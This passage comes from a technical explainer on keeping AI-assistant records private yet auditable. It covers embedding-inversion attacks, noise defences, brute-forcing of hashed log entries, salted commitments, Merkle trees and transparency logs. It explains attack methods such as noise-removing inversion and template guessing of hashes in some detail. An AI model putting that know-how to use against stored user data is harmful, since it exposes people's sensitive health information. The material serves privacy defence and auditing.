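Elaasar and Lopes trained vec2text against two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and against GTR-base for comparison. They took 800 texts in each of five categories. All were between 60 and 80 characters long, a range that includes the woman's question, at 62. The table shows the percentage of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces.

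| Category | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| The general instructions, paraphrased | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short pieces of program code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

Elaasar and Lopes took the health-related texts from a public collection of instructions to chatbots, not from patient records, by searching for words such as "symptom", "drug" and "diagnosis". Many of the texts follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of...", which may be why the attack did so well on them. The woman's question is more personal and less formulaic, so the 24.5% for general instructions may be a better guide to her risk.

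Texts that the attack didn't recover exactly were often close. The average BERTScore for the health-related instructions and the OpenAI model was 97.9 out of 100. BERTScore uses a language model to compare two texts word by word in context. A reconstruction with "hepatitis" in place of "HIV" could also score highly, so the average doesn't show how often the attack recovered the correct diagnosis. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure the recovery of names, numbers or sensitive attributes.

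They list several other limits. They trained each attack once, so they cannot say how much the results would vary between runs, and they tested only English. They also ran no control in which the attack received the wrong vector or none, so some of the success may come from the language model's tendency to write common questions. That tendency alone seems unlikely to have reproduced nearly half of the health questions word for word, but it could explain part of the gap between categories.

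A longer search could also recover more than these percentages. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction and followed one candidate at a time, whereas the 92% result for GTR-base, measured on different texts, took fifty rounds and followed several candidates. An attacker with one valuable vector can run the longer search. Training the attack takes more computation, about 62 hours on five high-end graphics chips for the OpenAI model.

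### Attacks that need less preparation

Vec2text needs about 5 million pairs of texts and embeddings for each embedding model it attacks, and the attacker must pay for a query to get each pair. Later methods reduce this requirement. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes ZSInvert, in which a general-purpose language model proposes wordings and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. Its correction model is trained once and then works for every embedding model. In *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025), the attacker trains a text generator for their own embedding model, then uses a few leaked samples to learn to convert the victim's vectors into that model's vectors.

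*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares the assumptions behind these methods and three others. GEIA (2023) trains a language model to write the text directly from the vector, without rounds of correction. TEIA (2024) builds a stand-in for an embedding model that the attacker cannot query. Zero2Text (2026) converts vectors much as ALGEN does but learns the conversion during the attack.

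| Attack | Must query the victim's embedding model? | Data needed besides the stolen vector | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text | Yes | About 5 million pairs of text and vector | Two models for each embedding model |
| GEIA | Yes | Pairs made from texts similar to the victim's | One model for each embedding model |
| TEIA | No | A small leaked set of pairs | A stand-in for the embedding model and an attack on it |
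| ALGEN | Yes | From 1 to about 1,000 leaked samples | One reusable text generator |
| ZSInvert | Yes | None | One reusable correction model |
| Zero2Text | Yes | None | None |

Attacks that need less data can be much less accurate. Chen and colleagues measured the ALGEN attack with ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, on a scale they report out of 100. With one leaked sample, the attack scored about 10, so it recovered little of the text. With a thousand leaked samples, it scored about 46 for one open model and more than 41 for two OpenAI models. At those scores, an attacker can identify the subject of many texts but is far from recovering them word for word.

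All but one of these attacks require the attacker to know which embedding model the operator uses. Keeping the model's name secret offers little protection, because the search results can reveal it. Raelijohn and colleagues assume that the document library is public, like the assistant's drug leaflets, and that the attacker has a list of candidate models. The attacker asks the system a question, notes which documents it returns, runs the same search with each candidate and rules out those that return different documents. With 13 open models and three documents per search, 1,249 of 7,433 automatically generated questions were each enough to rule out every wrong candidate. Strings of random letters also worked in place of questions.

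### Random noise

An operator who needs the vectors for search can add a small random number to each entry before storing them. If *z* is the original embedding, the operator stores

*y* = *z* + *e*

where each entry of *e* comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Researchers call this Gaussian noise and usually set σ to 0.01. For an embedding of length 1 with 768 entries, like those from GTR-base, the noise moves the vector by about 0.01 × √768, or 0.28. That is a large move, but in a random direction. Search compares the vector with a question's vector, which points in one particular direction, and the noise along any single direction is only about 0.01. The ranking of the documents therefore barely changes.

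In *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how noise affects both search quality and Vec2text's ability to reconstruct the text. They used ten search datasets, with texts cut to 32 tokens. They scored search quality with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank near the top. Noise at σ = 0.01 changed this score by no more than 0.013 on any dataset, while Vec2text's BLEU scores fell from between 31 and 93 to between 4 and 9. On these numbers, noise seems to protect the text with almost no loss of search quality, although a simpler count of shared words still gave scores of 36 to 44 out of 100.

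But the attack in this test did nothing to counter the noise. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, built an attack that counters it. They assume a fairly weak attacker, who never sees a clean embedding and can query the embedding model only through an interface that adds fresh noise to every answer. Vec2text works poorly here because it subtracts one noisy vector from another, which increases the typical size of the noise from 0.28 to 0.39. As the guess improves, the real difference between the vectors shrinks but the noise doesn't, so the corrector responds increasingly to noise.

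Their method, DAEI, first trains a small network *h* to remove the noise. Normally this would require clean vectors to compare the output with. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using a statistical result from 1981, Stein's unbiased risk estimate, and train the network to minimise

‖*h*(*y*) − *y*‖² + 2σ² div *h*(*y*)

The first term keeps the output close to the noisy vector. In the second term, div *h*(*y*) measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. This penalises the network for copying *y*, since a network that reproduces every small change also reproduces the noise. Averaged over the noise, and apart from a constant, the sum equals the error against the clean vector, which the attacker has never seen. The attacker needs to know σ, but can estimate it to within about 1% by sending the same text ten times and measuring how much the returned vectors vary.

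DAEI then runs the vec2text loop using cleaned vectors for both the stolen embedding and each guess. The table shows BLEU scores at σ = 0.01, with F1 scores in brackets, both out of 100.

| Embeddings and attack | Texts like the training data (GTR-base) | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clean embeddings, vec2text | 63 (87) | 67 (85) |
| Noisy embeddings, vec2text trained on noisy vectors | 19 (58) | 17 (53) |
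| Noisy embeddings, DAEI | 49 (77) | 49 (77) |

DAEI thus recovers most of the accuracy lost to the noise. When the noise was doubled to σ = 0.02, its BLEU score on the first set of texts fell only to 40. ZSInvert, which also searches for texts with matching embeddings, scored about 1 on the same noisy vectors. The texts it found had embeddings similar to the stolen ones, but their words were mostly different from the originals.

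Wang and colleagues did not measure search quality, and they tested nothing longer than 32 tokens. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that noise at σ = 0.01 barely reduces search quality, but it now protects privacy much less than their own test of vec2text indicated. A defence that works only against attackers who don't account for it gives little protection to a log that an operator may keep for years.

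The same doubt applies to rounding. Seputis and colleagues rounded each embedding entry to eight bits and found that search scores on five datasets hardly changed, while vec2text's BLEU score fell from 59 to 19 on one dataset and from 36 to 27 on another. They used attack models that Morris and colleagues had trained on unrounded vectors, so the test doesn't show how well an attacker who trained on rounded vectors would do.

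### Noise with a guarantee, and noise aimed at sensitive words

Differential privacy sets a limit that holds whatever method the attacker uses, including one that removes noise. The version usually applied to embeddings depends on how far apart two texts are. A random procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two inputs *x* and *x′* and any set of outputs *O*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^(ε·d(*x*, *x′*)) · Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *O*]

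where d is the distance between the inputs. Two texts with almost the same embedding must produce almost the same range of noisy vectors, but the procedure may leave very different texts easy to tell apart. Because distance enters the formula, ε here is not comparable with the values for hidden states in the previous section. The limit can also be very loose. At ε = 10, a stored vector may be up to e^10, or about 22,000, times more likely to come from one text than from another that is one unit away.

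*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) describes SPARSE, a method for protecting information that the data owner names as sensitive, such as diseases. In that example, SPARSE takes sentences that mention diseases, makes copies with those words removed, and learns which entries of the embedding distinguish the originals from the copies. It then adds more noise to those entries and less to the others.

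The next table compares this with noise spread evenly over all entries, on a search task with financial questions. "Leakage" is the percentage of sensitive words that vec2text predicted correctly. A smaller ε means more noise.

| ε | Leakage, even noise | Leakage, SPARSE | Search score, even noise | Search score, SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77.4 | 77.4 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| 40 | 68.9 | 68.1 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
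| 20 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 32.2 | 32.7 |
| 10 | 35.2 | 31.6 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| 5 | 12.6 | 8.5 | 10.6 | 14.9 |

At ε = 20, search works almost as well as it does without noise, but the attacker still recovers more than half of the sensitive words. Even with SPARSE, adding enough noise to reduce that share to about a third lowers the search score by 30%. The tradeoff was better on a test of judging whether two sentences have similar meanings, where SPARSE at ε = 10 cut leakage from 60% to 19% and lowered the task score from 74 to 65. In embeddings of real clinical notes, SPARSE at the same ε reduced the leakage of diseases from 70% to 18%, compared with 23% for noise spread evenly.

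Targeting the noise helps, but less than adding more of it. Targeted noise also protects only what the owner names. If an operator listed diseases but forgot drug names, "antiretroviral" would have less protection than evenly spread noise gives it, although Tsai and colleagues found that words close in meaning to the protected ones also leaked less.

Testing a defence against only the most sophisticated attack can mislead. In their tests on the sentence-similarity data at ε = 5, vec2text recovered only 4% of the sensitive words from embeddings protected by SPARSE, while a much simpler classifier, which predicts which words occur in a text without reconstructing the text, recovered 18%. Nobody has yet reported running DAEI against SPARSE, and DAEI's denoiser assumes Gaussian noise, which SPARSE does not use.

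### What search itself gives away

Someone can confirm a guess about a record, or link two records, without reconstructing the text from its embedding. For example, an employer can embed the sentence "I am HIV-positive, can I take ibuprofen?" and look for stored vectors close to it. Search relies on the same comparisons, so noise that leaves search working also leaves it possible to confirm guesses and link records.

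Feng and colleagues replace each document's embedding with the embeddings of ten "shadow queries", which are questions written by a language model that someone might ask to find the document. Search scores stayed within 0.08 of those of the undefended system, and texts that vec2text recovered from single vectors shared fewer words with the documents than under Gaussian noise. But shared wording is a poor measure of privacy here. If the document is a patient's letter, a shadow query such as "Can people with HIV take ibuprofen?" reveals the important part in different words. Across the datasets, a document's ten shadow queries together contained between 48% and 80% of its tokens on average. Feng and colleagues also considered multiplying every vector by a secret number, but rescaling the vectors to length 1 undoes this.

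The health assistant has a simpler option, which is to delete the embedding of the woman's question once the search is finished. The only embeddings it has to keep are those of the drug leaflets, which are public. An operator who wants to keep the question's embedding, perhaps to group similar questions, should follow Elaasar and Lopes's advice and give it the access controls and deletion date that the question itself would have.

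## How a hash can stand in for a prompt or a reasoning trace

Embeddings leak because similar texts get similar vectors, so an attacker can tell when a guess is close and refine it. A cryptographic hash function gives no such feedback. It turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, and even the smallest change to the data produces an unrelated value. The widely used function SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Its hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and its hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

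The same bytes always give the same hash, so anyone who has the text can recompute the hash. For someone who has only the hash, there is no known method of finding a matching input that is better than trying inputs until one fits. Cryptographers call this property preimage resistance. There is also no known practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash, a property called collision resistance. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible texts than hashes, but finding one for SHA-256 would take about 2^128 attempts, or roughly 3 × 10^38.

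Collision resistance allows a hash to serve as a name. Suppose the health assistant's operator keeps conversations in a locked store and puts only their hashes in the log. Each hash is then a content address, which software can use to find the conversation. Anyone who receives the conversation can hash it and compare the result with the log. Software could also find the conversation by a serial number, but then someone could replace the text without anyone noticing. A content address could also serve as the reference whose format OpenTelemetry has yet to define. Bernstein's *Tracker audit log* describes content-addressed entries that are already used to record the changes AI agents make in a ticket tracker.

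Nobody seems to have published a finished standard for logging reasoning in this way, but two drafts from August 2026 come close. *NHE Reasoning-Audit Log* (Ruvalcaba, 2026) proposes a log with one entry for each reasoning step or tool call, in which the operator can keep the full text, only its hash, or neither. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) bans raw input and output from the log and defines a field for the hash of the reasoning trace. Both are individual submissions to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

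### One fixed form

A hash function works on bytes, and the same information can be written as many different byte sequences. A program might write a tool call as {"drug":"ibuprofen","mg":400} and, after an update, as {"mg": 400, "drug": "ibuprofen"}. The tool would treat these as the same request, but their hashes would be different. A database that reorders fields when it exports them could therefore make every record look tampered with, even though the information is unchanged.

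Engineers avoid this by agreeing on a canonical form, meaning only one permitted way to write each piece of data. Sharif requires RFC 8785, a set of rules for JSON, a common data format, that fixes the order of fields, removes optional spaces and allows only one way to write each number. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a logging system for AI agents that uses a strict binary format instead. They consider JSON too error-prone, partly because of fractions and accented letters. For example, "é" can be stored as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, and the two look identical on a screen.

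Joining fields causes another ambiguity. Ruvalcaba points out that "ab" followed by "c" gives the same bytes as "a" followed by "bc", so two different entries could have the same hash without anyone breaking the hash function. To prevent this, the draft puts the length of each field in front of it and marks a missing field differently from an empty one.

For a prompt, the safest choice is to hash the exact bytes that the operator's software sent to the model, including the standing instructions and any facts from the woman's account. A hash of her typed question alone would leave out part of what the model read. Hidden states are harder to hash because the same prompt can produce slightly different numbers on different runs.

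### Guessing the text behind a hash

If the content of a log entry is predictable, an attacker may be able to recover it from its hash by hashing one likely text after another and looking for a match. Sharif writes that the hash "cannot be reversed to recover the original data", which is mathematically true, but this attack doesn't require reversing the hash.

Someone who expects questions like the woman's can write a template with blanks for the age, the condition and the drug. With 80 ages, 1,000 conditions and 500 drugs, the number of versions is

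80 × 1,000 × 500 = 40,000,000

In a published benchmark, one RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, computed about 26.8 billion SHA-256 hashes a second. According to Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers*, the card also beat two far more expensive data-centre chips in tests that included SHA-256. At 26.8 billion hashes a second, 40 million take 1.5 milliseconds. The question is 62 bytes long, though, and SHA-256 needs two passes for a text longer than 55 bytes, so 3 milliseconds is a fairer estimate. An attacker who doesn't know the wording could try a million different templates in about 50 minutes.

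The guess has to match every byte, which gives some protection. If the operator hashes the whole prompt, the attacker also needs the prompt's standing instructions and the facts from the woman's account. The operator's own staff may know the instructions and be able to look up the facts. A long reasoning trace is much harder to guess because it contains hundreds of small choices of wording.

But logging formats often hash a conversation in small pieces. Sharif's draft requires a hash of the parameters of every tool call. Suppose the assistant sends two drug names, one of them an antiretroviral, to its interaction checker. If there are 500 possible drugs, an attacker has 250,000 ordered pairs to try, which takes about 10 microseconds. Ruvalcaba's entries include the exact length of the content next to its hash, so an attacker can skip every candidate of the wrong length. The software library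 a1 (*provenance.rs* on Docs.rs) hashes each of an agent's "thoughts" separately. It draws a random value for each trace but doesn't mix it into the thought hashes.

Plain hashes also let a reader link records that contain identical text. If someone asks the same question in the same words on different days and from different accounts, and the software adds nothing else to the prompt, the two prompt hashes are identical. If an assistant always refuses with the same sentence, a reader can hash that sentence and find every refusal in the log.

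The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor caution in *Introduction to the hash function as a personal data pseudonymisation technique* (2019) that hashing can carry a high risk of identifying the original message. The risk grows with what the attacker knows about the inputs. A law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority and EDPS Release Guidance on Hashing*, gives the example of hashes known to come from the Spanish phone numbers of a single operator.

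### A fresh salt for every record

The remedy is to make the input unguessable. For each text *m*, the operator draws a new random value *r* of 256 bits, called a salt, and stores

*c* = *H*(*r*, *m*)

in the log, where *H* is the hash function applied to the salt followed by the text. The value *c* is a commitment. The operator keeps *r* and *m* somewhere else. To open the commitment later, it hands both to an auditor, who computes *H*(*r*, *m*) and checks that the result is *c*. Because *c* is also the ordinary hash of the salt and text together, it still works as a content address for the pair.

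A commitment must be hiding, which means that someone who sees only *c* learns nothing useful about *m*. Cryptographers test this with a game in which an attacker picks two texts, the operator commits to one at random, and the attacker tries to tell which. The commitment is hiding if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than chance. An employer who suspects that the woman has HIV would have to test the guess with each of about 10^77 possible salts.

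The commitment must also be binding, which means that the operator can't open *c* as a different text. Doing so would require another salt and text, *r′* and *m′*, with the same hash, and collision resistance rules that out in practice. The salt needs a fixed length, because otherwise the operator could claim that its last few bytes were the start of the text.

Hiding requires more of the hash function than binding does. *VeriRouter* (2026), which uses commitments to check how a service assigns requests to different models, derives hiding by treating the function's outputs as truly random and using a fresh secret salt of at least 252 bits. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a scheme for verifying what a commercial model computed, uses a fresh 256-bit salt for each logged value and another for the final hash of the whole request. Without that last salt, even an empty response would be recognisable,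 because it would always have the same hash.

The salts have to be as hard to access as the conversations. Password databases often keep the salt next to the hash, which slows down an attacker who wants to crack thousands of passwords at once. But here, an employer who had the salt could again test all 40 million candidates in 3 milliseconds.

An operator could instead use a keyed hash, such as HMAC, which mixes one secret key into the hash of every record. This also stops outsiders from guessing the content and leaves less to store.

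| | A fresh salt for each record | One key for all records |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical questions | Get different values | Get the same value |
| Secrets to keep | 32 bytes per record | One key |
| Letting an auditor check one record | Hand over its salt and text | Hand over the key, or do the check for the auditor |
| If a secret leaks | Anyone can test guesses about one record | Anyone can test guesses about every record |
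| Destroying a secret | Cuts one record off from its text | Cuts off every record |

A keyed hash suits an operator who needs to count repeated questions, since identical texts produce the same hash. Fresh salts are better for a log that outsiders will audit one record at a time. Computing each salt from a master key and the entry number saves space, but the operator then can't destroy a single salt, because the master key can recreate it.

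### What remains when the salt is gone

If the operator destroys both the text and the salt, the commitment becomes a random-looking number that nobody can connect to the woman's question, even if they guess the question exactly. In *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, reaches much the same technical conclusion. It adds the conditions that the salt was well chosen and never leaked and that nobody has broken the hash function. Plain hashes, in its view, generally don't protect personal data well enough for a public blockchain. (Whether a leftover commitment still counts as personal data is a legal question.)

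The EDPB makes its strongest statement only about "perfectly hiding" commitments, which would withstand unlimited computing power. A salted SHA-256 hash does not quite meet that standard. Someone who could try all 2^256 salts with a wrong guess would have about a 37% chance of finding none that produced the logged value, and could then rule the guess out. No one can carry out such a search, so the difference is theoretical.

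Deleting the text but keeping the salt is a more serious mistake, because the text is then as easy to guess as it would be from a plain hash. Sharif's draft has a related weakness. When a user asks for deletion, the operator replaces the record with a "tombstone", which should keep a plain hash of the erased content if the original record had one. An attacker could still recover a short tool call from that hash.

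Destroying the salt also means that the woman can no longer use the log to show that an answer she saved is genuine. An operator could avoid this by sending her the answer's salt along with the answer. She could then prove what the assistant told her even after the operator had deleted its own copy.

### Chaining the entries

A commitment fixes a text but doesn't stop the operator from deleting the whole log entry or moving it. A hash chain makes such changes visible by including in each entry the hash of the one before. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that decides which tools an AI agent may use, computes the hash of entry *i* as

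*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, content of entry *i*)

If someone changes entry 3, its hash no longer matches the value stored in entry 4, and if they remove entry 3, entry 4 refers to a missing entry.

The aiAuthZ chain covers hashes of the content but not the encrypted content itself. The operator can therefore erase old content without breaking the chain, and it adds a new entry to record the erasure. Sharif's design is clumsier, because a tombstone replaces a chained entry but has a different hash, and the software that checks the chain must make an exception for it.

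A chain does not protect its last entry, because nothing comes after it. Someone who controls the whole log can also change any entry and recompute every later hash. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype, adding an event to the chain took about 48 microseconds, so rebuilding a million entries would take less than a minute. Ruvalcaba says a chain offers "tamper-evidence, not authorship", and requires operators to sign the chain or publish its latest hash elsewhere if they must rule out a complete rewrite.

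### Merkle trees

Checking one entry in a chain means going through its neighbours, and an auditor who wants to trace the entry to a hash published months later needs everything in between. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. It combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. With four log entries, the operator first hashes each entry to get *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄, and then computes

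*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂)

*h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄)

root = *H*(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

Suppose an auditor already has the root and the operator wants to prove that entry 3 belongs to the tree. The operator sends the entry together with *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The auditor hashes the entry to get *h*₃, combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, and combines *h*₁₂ with *h*₃₄ to compute a root. If this matches the root the auditor already has, entry 3 was in the tree, in that position, when the operator computed the root. The auditor doesn't see entries 1, 2 or 4. The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size, so for a million entries it needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

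Real designs add a tag showing whether a hash comes from an entry or from a pair of hashes, as in the formal definition in *PrivaDE* (2025). Without the tag, someone could present *h*₁ and *h*₂ joined together as a log entry.

The proof for entry 3 includes the hash of entry 4, which may concern another patient. If entry 4 contained nothing secret or random, the auditor could guess its contents and check the guess against the hash. *Trust but Verify* (2021) gives every item in the tree its own random value, so that the proof for one reveals nothing about the rest. Entries made of salted commitments already have this protection.

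*MemMark* (2026) combines these parts to record how an AI agent changes its long-term memory. Each sampled decision gets a commitment with its own random value, the commitments for a session form a Merkle tree, and the system signs the root. Each record includes its own proof, so an auditor can check it even if other records are missing.

### Letting outsiders watch the log

A root protects the log only if the operator can't quietly replace it. Certificate Transparency, which the IETF published as RFC 6962 in 2013 and revised as RFC 9162 in 2021, solved this problem for the certificates used to verify a website's identity. Each log is a growing Merkle tree. Its operator regularly signs and publishes the current root and the number of entries, and outsiders save these signed roots.

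Suppose an outsider saved the root when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The log's operator sends one more hash, *h*₅₆₇₈, which covers the four new entries. The outsider computes

*H*(old root, *h*₅₆₇₈)

and compares it with the new root. A match proves that the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. If the operator has altered or removed entry 3, no value it can find for *h*₅₆₇₈ will make the old root fit. The operator might instead show one version of the log to a court and another to a regulator. If the two compare notes, they will have different signed roots for the same number of entries, and the signatures prove who produced both.

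Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a chain, a Merkle tree and published roots on an artificial log of 10,000 events. They made each kind of change at ten positions, including the last two, and counted how often their checking program detected the change.

| Change to the log | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With roots published outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
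| Deleting an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swapping entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Showing two versions of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain did not detect changes to the final entry. Two versions of a log are each internally consistent, so they can be detected only with a root that the operator can't take back. These results follow from how the parts work, and the test mainly confirms that the program implements them correctly.

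An operator can publish its roots by sending them to a timestamping service, which returns a signed statement of the time, or to a transparency log that someone else runs. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) stresses that if the log sits inside the operator's own systems, everyone must still trust the operator. Several IETF drafts therefore build on SCITT, a general design for transparency logs. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) relies on the outside log to detect conflicting versions and entries missing from the end. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) gives the log to an independent custodian, who checks that the entries are in order and that none is missing.

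Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a public blockchain, mainly for disputes between organisations that never agreed on whom to trust. Publishing a root every 100 events would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. For an internal audit, they consider a hash chain enough if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite. Entries added since the last published root can still be rewritten, which at one event a second means up to 100 seconds of the log.

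### The entry for one question

With these parts, the operator can write a reference-only log, which holds commitments and event data but none of the content. Here is what the log might keep from the woman's question. The hashes are invented and shortened.

| Field | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 48,213 | Counter |
| Time | 5 October 2026, 09:14:07 UTC | Clock of the logging software |
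| Conversation | k7d2-91fe | Random, new for each conversation |
| Model version | health-assistant 3.2, weights 5be1…c07a | Plain hash of the model's weights |
| Prompt | 9f2c…41ab | *H*(salt 1, full prompt) |
| Reasoning trace | 03d7…e86f | *H*(salt 2, trace) |
| Answer | c51e…7b20 | *H*(salt 3, answer) |
| Tool call 1 | medication list; request a80b…19d4; result 6e33…f05c | Salts 4 and 5 |
| Tool call 2 | interaction checker; request 2b97…d8e1; result f41a…630e | Salts 6 and 7 |
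| Scores | factual error 0.07; manipulation 0.02 | Probes that read the hidden states during the conversation |
| Content | in sealed store | Set by the operator's policy |
| Previous entry | 71f0…2d9c | Hash of entry 48,212 |

The weights get an unsalted hash because they contain nothing about the woman, and outsiders may want to check that two entries came from the same model. The conversation number is random because an account number would connect Monday's question with Thursday's signed letter to the landlord. The sealed store, which holds the encrypted text and the salts, can also hold the link between the conversation number and her account. Each text has its own salt, so the operator can reveal the answer without revealing the prompt or the trace.

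The entry still shows that somebody used the interaction checker at 09:14, and a topic score labelled "HIV medication" would reveal the subject that the salt was meant to hide. An operator should also consider carefully whether to add the length of each text, as Ruvalcaba's draft does, because salting a commitment doesn't hide a length recorded beside it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues record the action that a model proposed but leave out its reasoning trace. They argue that traces vary between providers and versions, that they raise privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers from logging them. A salted commitment addresses most of the privacy concern, but anyone who wants to open it later must still store the trace.

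### What the entry proves

Suppose the woman falls ill after following the advice and sues. The operator gives the court the text of the answer and salt 3. An expert for either side computes the hash, finds c51e…7b20 in entry 48,213, and follows a Merkle proof from the entry to a root that an outside log received that same morning. The court now knows that the operator committed to this text and that the entry falls between 48,212 and 48,214. It also knows that the text existed by the time the outside log received the root, so the operator can't have altered the answer after learning of the lawsuit.

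The court still doesn't know whether the assistant gave that answer, because the operator's software could have sent one text to the woman and committed to another. If she saved the answer on her phone, she can compare the two. Sharif's draft reduces this risk by recommending that, in more trusted deployments, a separate component, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools, write and sign the records. It also requires some entries to be written before the action, because an entry written afterwards can't show that a safety check came first.

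A matching trace proves even less about why the model answered as it did, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer. The trace may also be incomplete, because many commercial providers return only a summary and an operator can commit only to what it receives. *CoIn* (2025) has the provider make the commitment instead, by building a Merkle tree over the hidden reasoning tokens and giving the root to an auditor. A customer who suspects an inflated bill can then pick tokens at random and have their entries in the tree checked. This tests the number of tokens without showing the customer the reasoning.

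A hash can't reveal an event that never reached the log, so Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals. If an agent's action bypasses the recorder, the chain continues from the previous event to the next, with every hash correct. They suggest, but haven't built, a recorder running in hardware that can prove which program it is running, so that outsiders wouldn't have to take the operator's word that every action went through it. The woman may be able to show a gap herself if she has a saved, timestamped answer and the log has no entry for that minute.

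### When nobody has kept the content

A reference is useful only while someone has the text it refers to. If the operator has deleted the conversation and the woman saved nothing, entry 48,213 still proves that a certain version of the assistant answered someone at 09:14 after calling two tools. It can't show whether the assistant told her to see a pharmacist or to take as much ibuprofen as she liked. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their own system has the same limit, because the published root proves that a log existed but can't be used to recover lost content.

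Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, avoid the problem by putting the messages themselves in the verifiable record, which makes the record as sensitive as the conversation.

A short text may still be recoverable if its salt survives. The operator could recover the woman's question by testing the same 40 million versions against the prompt commitment, as long as it still had the instructions and account facts that went with the question. The same method could recover the two drug names sent to the interaction checker. It would almost certainly fail on a trace of several hundred words, and the assistant's answer, which is what the court wants to see, is probably also too long to guess.

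## Checking a record by running the model again

The log entry for the woman's question contains two scores, 0.07 for factual error and 0.02 for manipulation. Probes computed them from hidden states that no longer exist. But anyone who has the text, the exact model version and its settings can run the model over the conversation again, obtain the hidden states and apply the same probes. For a consultation of 4,112 tokens, the operator then has to keep about 16 kB of text instead of 1 GB of hidden states. It also has to keep the weights of every old model version whose records someone might want to check.

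The second run is much faster than the first because the auditor already has all the tokens and can feed them into the model together. The assistant had to write them one at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that used other people's computers to generate training text for a reasoning model, checking was up to 100 times as fast as generating.

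An auditor can check a recorded probe score of 0.07 by running the model again and seeing whether the new score is close. If the log holds a hash of the hidden states, the new run must reproduce those states exactly for the hashes to match.

### Why the last digits change

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with the 1.00, it gets 1.004, rounds this to 1.00, adds the other 0.004 and rounds to 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

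Changing one number in a hidden state from 1.00 to 1.01 would hardly affect a probe's output. But if the software stores the two values as the digits 100 and 101, their SHA-256 hashes begin with ad573668 and 16dc368a. One such difference among a hidden state's 4,096 numbers changes the hash of the whole vector.

The order of additions depends partly on things unrelated to the conversation. Chips process several users' requests together in a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the software changes the order of additions with the size of the batch because this is faster. The woman's hidden states therefore depend very slightly on how many other people were using the assistant at 09:14. A different type of chip or a software update can also change them.

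Sometimes the difference changes the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran the same input through a Qwen3 model 1,000 times, always choosing the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different outputs. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 16 of 20 repeated runs matched the first run token for token.

An operator can prevent this by fixing the order of the additions. *Vosti* (2026) describes a system that does this and produces bit-for-bit identical token scores however the software groups the requests. *EigenAI* (2026) settles disputes by repeating the computation exactly and checking whether the two results are equal. With such a system, an operator could log a salted hash of the hidden states and check it later. But a fixed order gives up some of the parallel work that makes the chips fast. Vosti's guarantee also holds only for a fixed model and deployment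 configuration, and if the woman sues three years later, the operator may have replaced its chips.

### Committing to the original numbers

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, avoid having to reproduce the exact numbers by committing to the ones the model computed the first time. They want to catch providers who sell one model and secretly run a cheaper one. Their procedure has six steps:

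1. The operator publishes a hash of the full-precision model.
2. While the model answers, the software records the scores behind each choice, such as which token to write next. To save space, it can record just which options scored highest.
3. The operator sends the user a salted hash of these records along with the answer.
4. An auditor posing as an ordinary customer sends random questions. After receiving an answer, the auditor reveals who they are and asks for proof.
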